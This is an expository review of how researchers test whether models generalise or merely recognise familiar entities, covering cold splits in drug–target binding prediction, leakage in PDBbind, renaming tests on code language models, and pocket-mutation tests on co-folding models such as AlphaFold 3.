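In drug–target prediction, a model receives a molecule and a protein and estimates whether, or how strongly, they bind. Researchers have no generator that can produce new drugs and proteins with known binding, so they re-divide existing data to test on new entities. Each example contains two entities, so there are four possible splits. A *warm* split shuffles the drug–protein pairs, so a test pair is new but its drug and protein usually both occur in training. A *cold-drug* split keeps all test drugs out of training, and a *cold-protein* split does the same with test proteins. In a *cold-pair* split, both the drug and the protein are new.

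*HierDTA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for all four splits on two common datasets. It uses the concordance index, which is the probability that a model correctly ranks two pairs that bind with different strengths. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The table shows results for an older model, a recent competitor and the paper's own model, HierDTA.

| Dataset and model | Warm | Cold drug | Cold protein | Cold pair |
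|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis, GraphDTA | 0.880 | 0.678 | 0.729 | 0.579 |
| Davis, DMFF-DTA | 0.894 | 0.742 | 0.840 | 0.655 |
| Davis, HierDTA | 0.905 | 0.710 | 0.854 | 0.704 |
| KIBA, GraphDTA | 0.848 | 0.713 | 0.610 | 0.601 |
| KIBA, DMFF-DTA | 0.889 | 0.753 | 0.748 | 0.667 |
| KIBA, HierDTA | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.753 | 0.675 |

On the warm split, the newer models appear to have little room left to improve. On cold pairs, they keep about half of their advantage over guessing, or less. In the Davis dataset, which has 68 drugs and 442 proteins, all seven models that Xu and colleagues tested on cold splits ranked pairs worse when the drug was new than when the protein was new. In KIBA, which has 2,111 drugs and 228 proteins, all seven did worse when the protein was new. In both datasets, the models generalised less well to the kind of entity with fewer examples in training. This agrees with the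 theory that a small number of entities favours a lookup, but a simpler explanation is that 68 drugs may not contain enough chemistry to learn a good rule from.

Few developers run these tests. Khan and Shuvo (2026) reviewed the field in *Recent Advances in Deep Learning-Based Drug-Target Binding Affinity Prediction* and found cold-split results for only three of the methods they covered. One of them, AttentionMGT-DTA, fell from 0.891 on Davis to 0.613 when both the drug and the protein were new. Guessing scores 0.5, so the model lost about 71% of its advantage over guessing, although the review describes the drop as 31% of the original score. Another, PocketDTA, fell from 0.892 to 0.680 on KIBA.

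Other studies predict only whether a pair binds, and score the predictions by AUC. *Attending on Multilevel Structure of Proteins Enables Accurate Prediction* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared seven models on four datasets. On the DrugBank dataset, the AUC was between 0.760 and 0.849 for new drugs, but between 0.497 and 0.583 when both the drug and the protein were new, which is close to guessing. On a dataset of human proteins, the best model still reached 0.818 on cold pairs. The difficulty of a cold-pair split therefore depends on how much the new pairs in a dataset have in common with the old ones.

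Some results look better. In *Drug-Target Interaction Prediction via Hierarchical Sequential Cross-Attention*, Henni, Abdelali and colleagues (2026) started from two networks pretrained on large collections of molecules and protein sequences, without any binding results. Their model's AUC was 0.92 on warm splits, 0.87 for new proteins and 0.85 for new drugs. This pretraining gives a new protein a representation that overlaps with those of familiar proteins, which an arbitrary ID number cannot do. But its benefit in this test was modest. The much older DeepDTA, which has no such pretraining, scored 0.85 for new proteins and 0.85 for new drugs. Henni and colleagues held out either drugs or proteins, never both.

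### How a molecule's record gives it away

A fall on new entities suggests that recognition helped on old ones, but it doesn't reveal what the model gained by recognising them. Chatterjee, Walters and colleagues (2023) answered this for drug–target models in *Improving the generalizability of protein-ligand binding predictions with AI-Bind*. They treated the training data as a network, with a link between a molecule and a protein for every recorded test. For each molecule or protein they calculated the *degree ratio*

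ρ = *k*⁺ / (*k*⁺ + *k*⁻),

where *k*⁺ is the number of recorded tests in which it bound and *k*⁻ is the number in which it did not. A compound with one positive and two negative results has a ratio of 0.33.

In the data used to train the model DeepPurpose, 92% of the 10,416 molecules and 52% of the proteins had only positive or only negative results. A model can do well on such a molecule by recognising it and repeating its usual answer. Researchers also tend to test some proteins and molecules far more than others, and those tested most bound more strongly on average. The heavily tested ones supply most of the pairs in a random test set, so a model that learns their records scores well overall.

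Chatterjee and colleagues then built a predictor that uses only the counts of positive and negative links, with no chemical information. It matched DeepPurpose's AUC of 0.86 on a random split. Separating the test pairs by novelty gave the following scores.

| Test pairs | DeepPurpose | Counts only |
|---|---|---|
| Both molecule and protein known | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Only the protein new | 0.76 | 0.77 |
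| Both new | 0.61 | 0.50 |

The counts-only predictor has no information about a new pair, so it does no better than chance. DeepPurpose did somewhat better, but its result varied by 0.074 between repetitions, so this is weak evidence that it had learned any chemistry. In another experiment, the researchers shuffled the chemical structures and protein sequences while leaving the records in place. The AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.84. Each molecule now had the wrong structure, but DeepPurpose mostly used structures to tell molecules apart, and the wrong ones still allowed that.

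The middle row of the table also helps explain the results on cold splits. When only the protein is new, a model can still use the molecule's record, which is how the counts-only predictor reached 0.77. In a cold-drug split, a model can likewise use the protein's record. A good score with one new entity therefore doesn't show that a model has learned how molecules bind. The DrugBank results of Zhang and colleagues, high with one new entity and near chance with two, fit what we would expect from models that rely heavily on the records.

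Chatterjee's team also proposed a remedy, a system called AI-Bind. It adds non-binding examples by pairing molecules with proteins far from them in the network, so that more molecules and proteins have both binding and non-binding examples. It also learns its representations of molecules and proteins from larger collections without binding data, as Henni's team later did.

### Different names for nearly the same thing

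Holding out an ID doesn't guarantee a new entity if the database contains near-copies under other IDs. Davis may have this problem on a small scale, since Xu and colleagues count 442 proteins in it, while Khan and Shuvo count 379 unique ones. A much larger case involves PDBbind, a database of three-dimensional structures of proteins with molecules bound to them, along with the measured binding strengths. Developers commonly train on PDBbind and test on a separate set called CASF.

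Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, compared every CASF structure with every training structure. They measured similarity by the shape of the protein, the chemistry of the molecule and the molecule's position in the protein's pocket. They also checked whether the measured binding strengths were close, since a model can't predict one structure's strength by looking up a similar structure with a different strength. They found almost 600 closely matching pairs, which involved 49% of the CASF structures.

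To test how well recognition alone could predict binding strength, they wrote a method that finds the five most similar training structures and averages their binding strengths. Its predictions correlated with the true values at 0.716 on the 2016 version of CASF, competitive with some published neural networks. Comparing only the molecules worked almost as well, at 0.707. They also cite earlier studies in which some networks kept their CASF scores without any information about the protein, or without any about the molecule.

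Graber and colleagues then built a filtered training set, CleanSplit. They removed 4% of the training structures because they resembled the test set, and another 7.8% because they resembled each other. On the filtered data, the correlation fell to 0.653 for the five-neighbour method and to 0.625 for the version that used only the molecule.

They also retrained two published networks, Pafnucy and GenScore, on CleanSplit. Pafnucy's typical error rose from 1.046 with the original training data to almost 1.648, the error of the five-neighbour method. These errors are on a logarithmic scale where one unit is a tenfold difference in binding strength. GenScore's performance fell much less. The researchers' own network, GEMS, kept a high score, and its predictions became inaccurate when they removed the protein from its input. The overlap had therefore inflated some models' scores far more than others,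 and the official ranking could not show which ones.

Li, Guan and colleagues (2024) had already reorganised PDBbind in *Leak Proof PDBBind* to limit the similarity of both proteins and molecules across the training, validation and test sets. *Physical priors improve performance of structure-based binding affinity models* (2026) uses a leak-proof split of this kind. Newer studies can therefore report very different scores on "PDBbind" depending on which split they use.

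### Patients, hospitals and places

Each medical recording belongs to a patient and each patient to a hospital, so a split can separate patients while the training and test sets still share hospitals. Splitting by person was enough to show that recognising people had inflated the scores on Ugail and colleagues' brain recordings. In Zech and colleagues' chest X-ray study, the test patients were all new, but the model still scored well at the two training hospitals when pneumonia rates there differed sharply. Its weakness appeared only at a third hospital system, so splitting by patient alone would have missed it.

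The right level at which to split the data depends on where the model will be used. A hospital that builds a model for its own future patients needs a test on new patients, while a company that sells the model elsewhere needs a test on new hospitals. The second test is harder to do well because a study may have 20,000 patients but only three hospitals, and holding one out shows how the model does at a single new place. If that hospital resembles the others, the result will overestimate how well the model does elsewhere.

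The same problem arises in mapping, where a model can learn locations instead of identities. Suppose ecologists want to map the amount of wood in a forest from 1,000 measured plots, which lie in 50 clusters of 20. If they randomly assign 80% of the plots to training, each test plot will have about 15 neighbours from its own cluster in the training data. If the inputs include latitude and longitude, a model can divide the map into small boxes and return the average for each box. It will predict the test plots well without learning how rainfall or soil affects the trees. Holding out whole clusters removes those neighbours from the training data. For the test to work, the held-out areas must be wider than the distance over which neighbouring plots resemble each other.

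Even without coordinates, the model can identify a valley from its altitude, temperature and rainfall if that combination occurs nowhere else. The ecologists can't drop these measurements too, because they are also part of the mechanism. Which split is fairer depends on where the map will be used. A random split will overstate the map's accuracy if it will extend to a country where nobody has measured anything. But if the map will mainly fill gaps between measured plots, most of its points will have close neighbours, and holding out whole regions will make it look worse than it is.

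### Partial generalisation in a game

Most of these studies give one score for familiar entities and another for new ones. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (Onoda, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) tracked both as a model learned. The model, a network called WARC, was trained to predict the next picture in simple grid-based games. After pretraining on recordings of other games, it predicts the result of each move in a new game and then adjusts its weights based on what happened.

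The games are programs, so the researchers could read their rules and record each time a rule took effect. They scored only the squares that the rule changed, since a model that copies the previous picture gets 98.8% of all squares right. WARC's average accuracy on those squares was 3.7% when it had not yet seen the rule at work, and 69.1% over all occasions, including these. A lookup that searched earlier in the game for the same action and the same small neighbourhood of squares reached 32.9%.

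Onoda and colleagues tested whether WARC had learned rules or only remembered moves. They let it learn from one recording of a game, froze its weights and tested it on other recordings of the same game. They counted a move as seen if the first recording contained the same key press at the same place, or a click on the same object at the same square. After 10 to 19 examples of a rule, accuracy on unseen moves was about 80% for keys and 70% for clicks. A lookup tied to positions could not have done this, but the model was more accurate on seen key presses, so it had also learned something specific to places.

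The next level of each game was a harder test, with the same rules in a new layout. Accuracy for keys stayed close to that for unseen moves, while accuracy for clicks fell to about 40%. The model had learned rules that held for part of the game, and how much depended on the type of rule.

WARC also made the opposite mistake, generalising how an object moves but not what stops it. Once it had learned an object's movement, it often predicted that the object would pass through a wall. The first time something blocked a move, it left unchanged only 58% of the squares that should have stayed the same, compared with 89% for the version that had not learned from the game. Tests on new positions can therefore reveal overly broad rules as well as memorisation.

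### Whether a cold split is simply harder

These numbers do not necessarily show a fault. A molecule's past results are evidence about that molecule, and an expert chemist would also predict better with them. New entities may also be unusual in ways unrelated to novelty, such as being larger. Small cold tests are noisy too. A fifth of the drugs in Davis is only 14 drugs, and HierDTA's concordance index on cold pairs there varied by 0.057 between runs, so its lead of 0.014 over the next best model means little.

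Matching the test sets addresses the concern about unusual entities. In the PATTERN experiments, the fresh patterns differed somewhat in size from the familiar ones, but each method's scores on the fresh and size-matched sets were within about half a point of each other, so size could not explain a loss of 8.1 points. Keeping the test set fixed and changing only the training data is better still. The CKGConv networks trained with and without 20 patterns were tested on identical graphs, and the versions of Pafnucy trained on the original PDBbind and on CleanSplit also shared a test set. The PDBbind filter removed about 12% of the training structures, but that seems too small a loss to explain Pafnucy's decline to the level of a simple search.

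The chemist's advantage is harder to rule out because it remains even when the test set is the same, but a simple baseline helps. The pattern-blind predictor scored 86.5 on familiar patterns and 86.4 on fresh ones, so the fresh graphs were no harder for a method that never used the patterns' identity. A network that had merely lost useful extra evidence should have fallen only to about the predictor's level. On fresh patterns, GRASS scored 4.5 points below the predictor and PPGT scored 4.0 points below it.

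Another check is to compare the model with a baseline that can only recognise entities. If counting past results matches a neural network, as it did for DeepPurpose, the test gives no evidence that the network has learned more than the counts. The five-neighbour method is the equivalent baseline for PDBbind.

It also helps to grade test cases by similarity to the training data instead of dividing them into "seen" and "new". Researchers can sort the cases by distance from the nearest training case and plot the scores of both the model and a nearest-neighbour baseline. A lookup will get steadily worse with distance, while a model that has learned a rule should keep more of its accuracy and increasingly outperform the baseline. The game study did a coarse version of this with seen moves, unseen moves and a new level. In the PDBbind study, the five-neighbour method still had a correlation of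 0.653 after filtering, so distant resemblance can predict a good deal even in a "clean" test set.

Most real problems lack a counterpart to the pattern-blind predictor, a good method that cannot recognise entities and whose score shows how hard the new cases are. Physics-based docking programs come closest in drug research, but they are not accurate enough to show what a perfect rule would achieve. AttentionMGT-DTA's fall from 0.891 to 0.613 therefore reflects both the loss of a shortcut and the difficulty of predicting how an unfamiliar molecule will bind to an unfamiliar protein, and we cannot tell from the split alone how much each contributes.

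## Changing the name or changing the mechanism

The main weakness of a cold split is that its new cases may simply be harder. Counterfactual tests avoid this by using the same case twice and changing one thing about it. They reveal whether a model wrongly changes its answer when something is renamed, or wrongly keeps it when the mechanism is broken.

Let *f*(*i*, *m*) be a model's answer when the identifier is *i* and the mechanism is *m*. The renaming test compares *f*(*i*, *m*) with *f*(*i*′, *m*), and the mechanism-breaking test compares *f*(*i*, *m*) with *f*(*i*, *m*′). A model that gives every input the same answer passes the renaming test, and a model whose answer changes erratically after any edit will usually pass the mechanism-breaking test.

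More realistically, a network might contain both a lookup and a rule, recalling a stored answer when it recognises the identifier and working the answer out when it doesn't. Renaming an entity does little damage, because the network then uses the rule. But if researchers keep the familiar name and change the mechanism, the network recalls an answer that is no longer true. A model can therefore pass a renaming test and still use a lookup for every entity it knows.

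### One function, two edits

Program code is well suited to renaming tests because a computer uses variable names only to tell values apart. If a programmer replaces a name throughout a piece of code with one not already in use, the program still does the same thing, unless code elsewhere refers to the old name, as it might with a library function. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) therefore renamed only what a piece of code defines for itself, and checked that its parsed structure was otherwise identical.

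Here is an invented function that averages a list of prices:

```python
def average_price(prices):
    total = 0
    for price in prices:
        total = total + price
    return total / len(prices)
```

Renaming it misleadingly gives:

```python
def find_maximum(scores):
    highest = 0
    for score in scores:
        highest = highest + score
    return highest / len(scores)
```

Both versions return 5 for the numbers 2, 4 and 9. A model that predicts 9 for the second version has followed the names. The mechanism-breaking test keeps the original names and changes the calculation:

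```python
def average_price(prices):
    total = 0
    for price in prices:
        total = max(total, price)
    return total
```

This version returns 9, so a model that still predicts 5 has ignored the change.

### What models lose when code loses its names

In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) changed the names in code from two collections and gave the code to four language models. ClassEval contains realistic Python classes with descriptive names, while LiveCodeBench contains programming contest solutions, which often use single-letter names.

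In the first task, the models summarised what the code was for, and GPT-4o graded the summaries from 0 to 100. GPT-4o's score on whole ClassEval classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7 after the names were replaced, and the other three models lost between 11 and 20 points. GPT-4o recognised one class as the game Minesweeper from the original code, but after renaming it described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned the game. On LiveCodeBench the largest loss was 5.6 points, and Llama 4 Maverick gained slightly.

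These losses do not show that a model reasons badly, because a program's purpose depends partly on what the people who wrote it intended, and the name may be the only place where they recorded it. Le and colleagues therefore added the task of predicting a program's output, which does not depend on names. They selected the more complex programs, 37 from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench, and tried four kinds of new name. Numbered names such as "var1" are neutral. Look-alike names are strings of characters that are hard to tell apart. Foreign names come from an unrelated field such as medicine, and misleading names suggest the wrong behaviour. The table gives the percentage of correct first answers on LiveCodeBench, averaged over five runs.

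| Model | Original | Numbered | Look-alike | Foreign | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Every kind of renaming lowered every score, although the programs did the same thing. Misleading names lowered scores by about 3 points on average, compared with 14 for look-alike names. If the models had simply relied on what the names meant, misleading names should have done the most harm. Predicting an output requires tracking several values through many steps, and near-identical names probably make those values easy to confuse. A drop after renaming can therefore come from mixing up values as well as from relying on what a name means.

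Le and colleagues also ran an experiment that is closer to a mechanism-breaking test. They kept the programs but changed the inputs so that the correct output differed from the one in the published dataset. A model that recalled the published example instead of working through the program might then give the old output. On LiveCodeBench with the original names, GPT-4o gave the old output 13 times and Llama 4 Maverick 9 times. With look-alike names, each did so 5 times. With misleading names, GPT-4o did so 2 times and Llama 4 Maverick 3 times. DeepSeek V3 never did. The original names seem to have helped two of the models recall stored answers, but in too few cases to explain the whole loss in the table.

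### Neutral, random and misleading names

The choice of replacement also matters when models search code. In *CLARC*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a test from 1,245 C and C++ functions, each paired with a plain-English description. A search model turns both into vectors and ranks the functions by how close they are to a description. The researchers replaced names either with neutral placeholders such as "func_a" and "var_b" or with random strings. Unlike the random strings, the placeholders still show whether something is a function or a variable.

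The table shows the percentage of searches in which the right function came first. The simple functions use only standard components. The second group uses data types the programmers defined themselves, and the third calls other functions from the same project. The researchers included the code of those other functions.

| Functions and model | Original | Neutral | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Voyage | 81.0 | 76.1 | 72.7 |
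| Simple, OpenAI | 71.7 | 59.9 | 48.9 |
| Own data types, Voyage | 85.9 | 68.2 | 56.8 |
| Own data types, OpenAI | 71.9 | 25.0 | 19.2 |
| Helper functions, Voyage | 74.4 | 48.4 | 50.5 |
| Helper functions, OpenAI | 66.4 | 20.0 | 20.2 |

Random names were usually worse than neutral ones, though not for functions with helpers. Voyage's model still found three-quarters of the simple functions with neutral names, so it must represent a good deal of their structure. The drops were larger where a function's meaning depends on things the project defines. For example, renaming a data type from "Invoice" to "class_d" removes a clue to what its fields are about.

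Training on renamed code had limited success. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an older model, CodeT5+, on code with neutral names and scored it by mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if the right function always comes first and 50 if it always comes second. The gap between original and neutral names shrank from 18.7 points to 1.8 on simple functions, but only from 31 to 22 on functions with their own data types. The same training made OASIS, a stronger model, worse on functions with their own data types, with both original and neutral names.

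Random and neutral names cannot show whether a model would rely on a name that contradicts the code, so Shen and colleagues used names from an unrelated "donor" function. In one test, the model was given the renamed code with two descriptions, one of the code and one of the donor, and had to choose the one that matched the code. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, where guessing scores 50.

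| Model | Original names | Neutral names | Donor's names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8 | 81.4 | 52.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6 | 98.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0 | 98.6 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0 | 99.0 | 76.1 |

Three of the models lost almost nothing with neutral names, so the code alone contained enough information for them to choose correctly. They lost 20 to 25 points when the donor's names pointed to the wrong description. The donor's names replaced no more of the original names than the neutral ones did, so this loss came from the models giving too much weight to names, not from missing information.

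Misleading names did much more harm here than in Le and colleagues' test, probably because the tasks differed. A program's output can be predicted by following its steps without considering its purpose, but matching code to a description requires some idea of that purpose. Here, one of the two descriptions also agreed with the false names.

Shen and colleagues also asked models to finish incomplete functions. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 completed 86.2% correctly with the original names, 89.4% with neutral names and 57.5% with a donor's names. In one example, GPT-3.5-turbo received the start of a function that computes the average distance from the mean, but the function's name suggested counting odd and even numbers, and the model wrote code to do that. This is weaker evidence of a fault, because the name of an unfinished function is a reasonable guide to what the programmer wants, and a person might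 have done the same.

In a control experiment, the models had to state the type of a variable (whether it holds a number, a piece of text and so on) in 317 cases where the surrounding code determines the type. Changing the variable's name raised or lowered three models' accuracy by at most about three points. GPT-4o-mini scored slightly higher with a misleading name than with the original. Models seem to rely on names mainly when the answer takes some effort to work out from the code.

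Shen and colleagues warned the models that names might have been altered and asked them to replace the names with neutral ones before answering. Summaries of misleadingly named code improved but remained worse than those of the original code. Fine-tuning smaller models on anonymised code had a similar effect, but it lowered their scores on normal code. Removing names from training text had a comparable drawback, since it left the name-free language models without their stored facts.

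Nearly all the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the best current ones. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) examined a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, as it turned deliberately scrambled code back into readable code. The model kept wrong but plausible names from the scrambled version in its reconstruction. This shows that the problem still existed in early 2026, but it is a case study of one model on one task.

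### People and places in text

Renaming is harder to do cleanly in ordinary text than in code. A variable's name has no effect on what a program does, but a reader who sees "Paris" knows that the place is a large city in France with a river. Replacing the name can remove part of the mechanism along with the identifier.

Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, measured how anonymizing text affected five models' performance on eleven sets of questions. A program replaced each name with a category and a number, so that "London" became "LOC-1" throughout a text and "Berlin" became "LOC-2". It put the names back into the models' answers before grading.

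One question was about when a solar eclipse occurs. The model correctly chose the option that the Moon blocks the Earth from the Sun. When the program replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with placeholders but left "Moon", the model switched to the option that the shadow of LOC-1 falls on LOC-2. The replacement had removed information that the question relied on, namely which bodies it was about. A careful reader could still have found the answer by guessing that the two hidden places were the Earth and the Sun, since the Moon is between them whichever is which, but the original question did not require that guess.

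Another question gave the price of a euro as $1.36 yesterday and $1.40 today and asked what had happened to the currencies. Anonymisation hid both prices, which made the question impossible to answer. The model said the euro fell, and the grader marked this as an error. In a medical question, the program replaced three of the four answer options with placeholders, including the one listed as correct. The model leaned towards the only readable option and received full marks, although that was not the listed answer.

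On RGB, a set of questions that models answer from retrieved documents, GPT-4o mini's score fell from 0.80 to 0.32 and Qwen2.5-72B's from 0.82 to 0.38. On MUSR, a set of long problems that need several steps of reasoning, GPT-4o mini stayed at 0.70 and Qwen2.5-72B fell only from 0.75 to 0.73. Both sets mention dozens of names per question, so the number of names doesn't explain the difference. A plausible explanation is that MUSR problems describe their own characters, so a reader needs to know only which mentions refer to the same person. When the researchers replaced every name with the same blank, which also removes that information, GPT-4o mini's score on MUSR fell to 0.52.

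Removing names sometimes raised scores. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.70 to 0.78 and Qwen2.5-72B from 0.69 to 0.74, but GPT-4o mini slipped from 0.61 to 0.60. Deußer and colleagues suggest that, where scores rose, the names had triggered false associations from training, the kind of error a renaming test is meant to detect.

The main objection to treating any of these drops as a fault is that names are often real evidence. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) raises this objection in finance, where researchers hide company names so that a language model can't recall what happened to the shares afterwards. The same announcement may be a bad sign from a retailer near bankruptcy and a good sign from a profitable technology company, where it suggests disciplined cost control. Replacing the name with a placeholder removes this legitimate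 context along with the illegitimate knowledge of later share prices.

### Swapping one plausible name for another

Researchers can partly separate a model's reliance on a particular name from its use of what the name reveals by swapping in another plausible name and leaving the rest of the text unchanged. In an invented example, a model correctly answers 80% of questions about a set of company reports. It answers 62% correctly when placeholders replace the company names, and 77% when the replacements are the names of other companies of the same size, industry and financial health. These names preserve what the originals revealed about the kind of company, so the 3 points lost in the swap roughly measure reliance on the particular company. The other 15 points lost with placeholders come from the information they removed or from their strangeness.

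The replacement must match the original in every respect that affects the answer. Putting a profitable technology firm's name on a struggling retailer's announcement would change the mechanism too, so a different answer would be correct.

*MemoReason* (2026) ran a test of this kind on 400 questions about documents, chosen so that the right answer stayed the same after every edit. The edits replaced the names, the numbers and dates, or both. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct answered 58.25% of the questions correctly with the original documents and 54.47% when only the names changed, a drop of 3.78 points (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 6.73). When only the numbers and dates changed, its accuracy fell by just 0.60 points. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, by contrast, lost 4.45 points when the numbers and dates changed and less than 2 when the names did.

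A loss of a few points is far smaller than the collapse on RGB, although the two results are not directly comparable because the models and questions differ. The smaller loss suggests that much of the harm from anonymisation comes from lost information. The remaining loss is still a fault of sorts, because the documents contained what the models needed and the correct answer never changed. Some of it may occur because invented names are unfamiliar and harder to process, a problem that swapping equally familiar real names would avoid.

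To measure the effect of names, a study must change only the names and leave the rest of the text alone. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* that swapping real names for fictional ones in unchanged text affected models' judgements less than generating the text afresh did. A study that asks a language model to rewrite each passage with new names will mix the effect of the names with a larger effect of the rewriting.

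### Altering a protein's binding site

Drug research suits mechanism-breaking tests because researchers can use physics and chemistry to tell when an answer should change. *Co-folding models* take a protein's sequence and a small molecule's chemical formula, and predict the position of every atom when the two are together. The best known is AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs. On a standard test in which the model had to find the binding site itself, it placed about 81% of molecules within 2 ångströms of their measured position, compared with 38% for the best earlier method. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, slightly less than the length of a typical carbon–carbon bond.)

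A protein is a chain of amino acids, or *residues*, and the small molecule usually sits in a pocket lined by a few residues. The pocket's shape and electric charge hold the molecule in place, so they are the mechanism. The rest of the chain can serve as an identifier, because it indicates which protein this is and where molecules usually bind to it.

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, changed the pocket and left the rest of the chain alone. Their main example was CDK2, a protein of about 300 residues that binds ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. They changed the 11 residues that touch ATP in three ways. Turning all 11 into glycine, the smallest residue, removed the side chains that hold ATP. Turning them all into phenylalanine filled the pocket with bulky rings. In the third version, they replaced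 each residue with one that is very different in polarity *p* and volume *v*, using the distance

*d* = √[(Δ*p*/σ*p*)² + (Δ*v*/σ*v*)²],

where σ*p* and σ*v* are the standard deviations of the two properties. Small alanine became large tryptophan, for example, and positively charged lysine became glycine.

They gave each version to four co-folding models. All four had seen CDK2 with ATP in training.

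| Model | Original pocket | All glycine | All phenylalanine | Dissimilar residues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | Correct, error 0.2 Å | Same position, less exact | Moves, but stays drawn to the pocket | Stays in the pocket |
| RoseTTAFold All-Atom | Roughly correct, error 2.2 Å | Same position, error 2.0 Å | Stays entirely in the pocket | Stays in the pocket |
| Chai-1 | Correct | Almost unchanged | Stays entirely in the pocket | Stays in the pocket |
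| Boltz-1 | Correct | One end shifts slightly | Moves, but stays drawn to the pocket | Stays in the pocket |

Several of the predictions with phenylalanine or dissimilar residues had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. Boltz-1 and Chai-1 also showed signs of local chemistry in the third version, where they placed part of the ATP flat against a newly introduced tryptophan. This is a favourable contact, but ATP should no longer have been in that pocket.

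A test that breaks the mechanism needs evidence that the correct answer should change. Masters and colleagues checked theirs with simulations that let ATP move in and out of the pocket and estimated how likely it was to be bound. The probability was 0.61 for the original protein, 0.42 for the glycine version and 0.00 for the other two. The glycine result is therefore weak evidence against the models, since ATP would still bind a good part of the time. The other two versions provide stronger evidence, because all four models placed ATP in or near a pocket where it could not stay.

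CDK2 might be a special case because it was in the training data. The researchers repeated the experiment with MEK1 bound to an inhibitor, a complex that none of the models had trained on. AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 placed the inhibitor correctly in the original protein and in almost the same position after all three changes. RoseTTAFold All-Atom failed even with the original protein. MEK1 is an enzyme in the same broad family as CDK2, and the inhibitor occupies the pocket where ATP binds, so a model could recognise the family without having seen this example.

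The team then altered the pockets of all 285 proteins in the 2016 version of CASF, the test set that overlaps heavily with PDBbind, and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. After each kind of change, the model still put more than half of the molecules it had placed correctly in the original proteins in the same position. Its confidence score was a weak indicator of these errors. Among predictions with a confidence above 80 out of 100, between 42% and 52% kept the original position despite the altered pocket, compared with 78% when the pocket was intact.

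### Altering the molecule

The same study also changed the molecule while keeping the protein the same. Glucose binds to one enzyme through five groups that form hydrogen bonds, and the researchers blocked these one at a time by adding methyl groups. In the simulations, the probability of binding fell from 0.91 to 0.81 after one methyl group, 0.06 after two and zero after three. Chai-1 moved the glucose away too early, after the first methyl group. AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom moved it out gradually, and Boltz-1 still placed it close to the original site when all five groups were blocked.

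The last test replaced ATP's negatively charged tail with one, two or three positively charged groups. The pocket is also positively charged, so it should repel them, and the simulations showed no binding in any of the three cases. With three groups, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved the molecule partly out of the pocket, while RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 hardly moved it. The models therefore respond to chemistry and are not pure lookups, but they often respond too little, and the model that reacted fastest in one test was among the slowest in another.

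Masters and colleagues offer an explanation for the weak response to changes in the protein. Before most of these models predict anything, a search program looks for related sequences and known structures and adds them to the input. A protein with 11 altered residues is still closest to the same relatives, so the search probably returns the same results and the network receives nearly the same input as before. In effect, the search identifies the protein, and the altered residues are a small discrepancy in the evidence about its relatives.

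Simple memorisation doesn't explain everything, though. If the models were recalling individual training examples, proteins with more examples should have been more resistant to change. The researchers found no such correlation, and no clear difference between protein families.

### Mutations across the whole protein

*Structural Memorization in AlphaFold*, a 2026 study, extended the test from pockets to 200 whole proteins. AlphaFold 3 predicted the same structures with up to 40% of the residues mutated, even when the mutations were meant to destabilise the protein. Deleting 10% of the residues also left the predictions unchanged. The model's confidence scores identified the most accurate of its predictions at most 35% of the time, and tracked the quality of similar structures in the training data. ESMFold, which predicts a structure without searching for related sequences, was more sensitive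 to mutations, which fits the explanation that the search hides small changes.

An unchanged prediction can be correct, because natural proteins often keep the same shape after evolution has replaced more than half of their residues. A badly destabilised protein may have no fixed shape, and a model that must always output a structure cannot represent this well. The most informative cases in the study are therefore proteins known to switch between two shapes after small changes, and AlphaFold 3 failed to predict those switches too.

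*Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) provides the most direct evidence of the three, because it compares predictions with measured structures of mutated proteins rather than with anyone's expectation of what a mutation should do. AlphaFold 3 and the newer Boltz-2 both predicted the size of the structural changes with limited accuracy, and did worst for the most disruptive mutations.

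### Accurate positions despite weak physics

If co-folding models recognise proteins instead of calculating forces, they should do worse on unfamiliar cases. Škrinjar and colleagues found in 2025 that the models' accuracy did decline as test structures became less similar to those in the training data.

The models look much better in a large test on new molecules. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* used structures that a drug-discovery team had measured but not yet published, all showing small molecules bound to Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. The revised version includes 551 molecules, 489 of which had measurements clear enough to score. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed roughly 70% of these within 2 ångströms of the measured position, and Boltz-2 placed 53%. DOCK3.7, a conventional docking program that scores how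 well a molecule fits a given pocket, placed 40%. AlphaFold 3 did about as well on molecules that resembled nothing in its training data as on familiar ones, and placed some of the unfamiliar ones to within 1 ångström.

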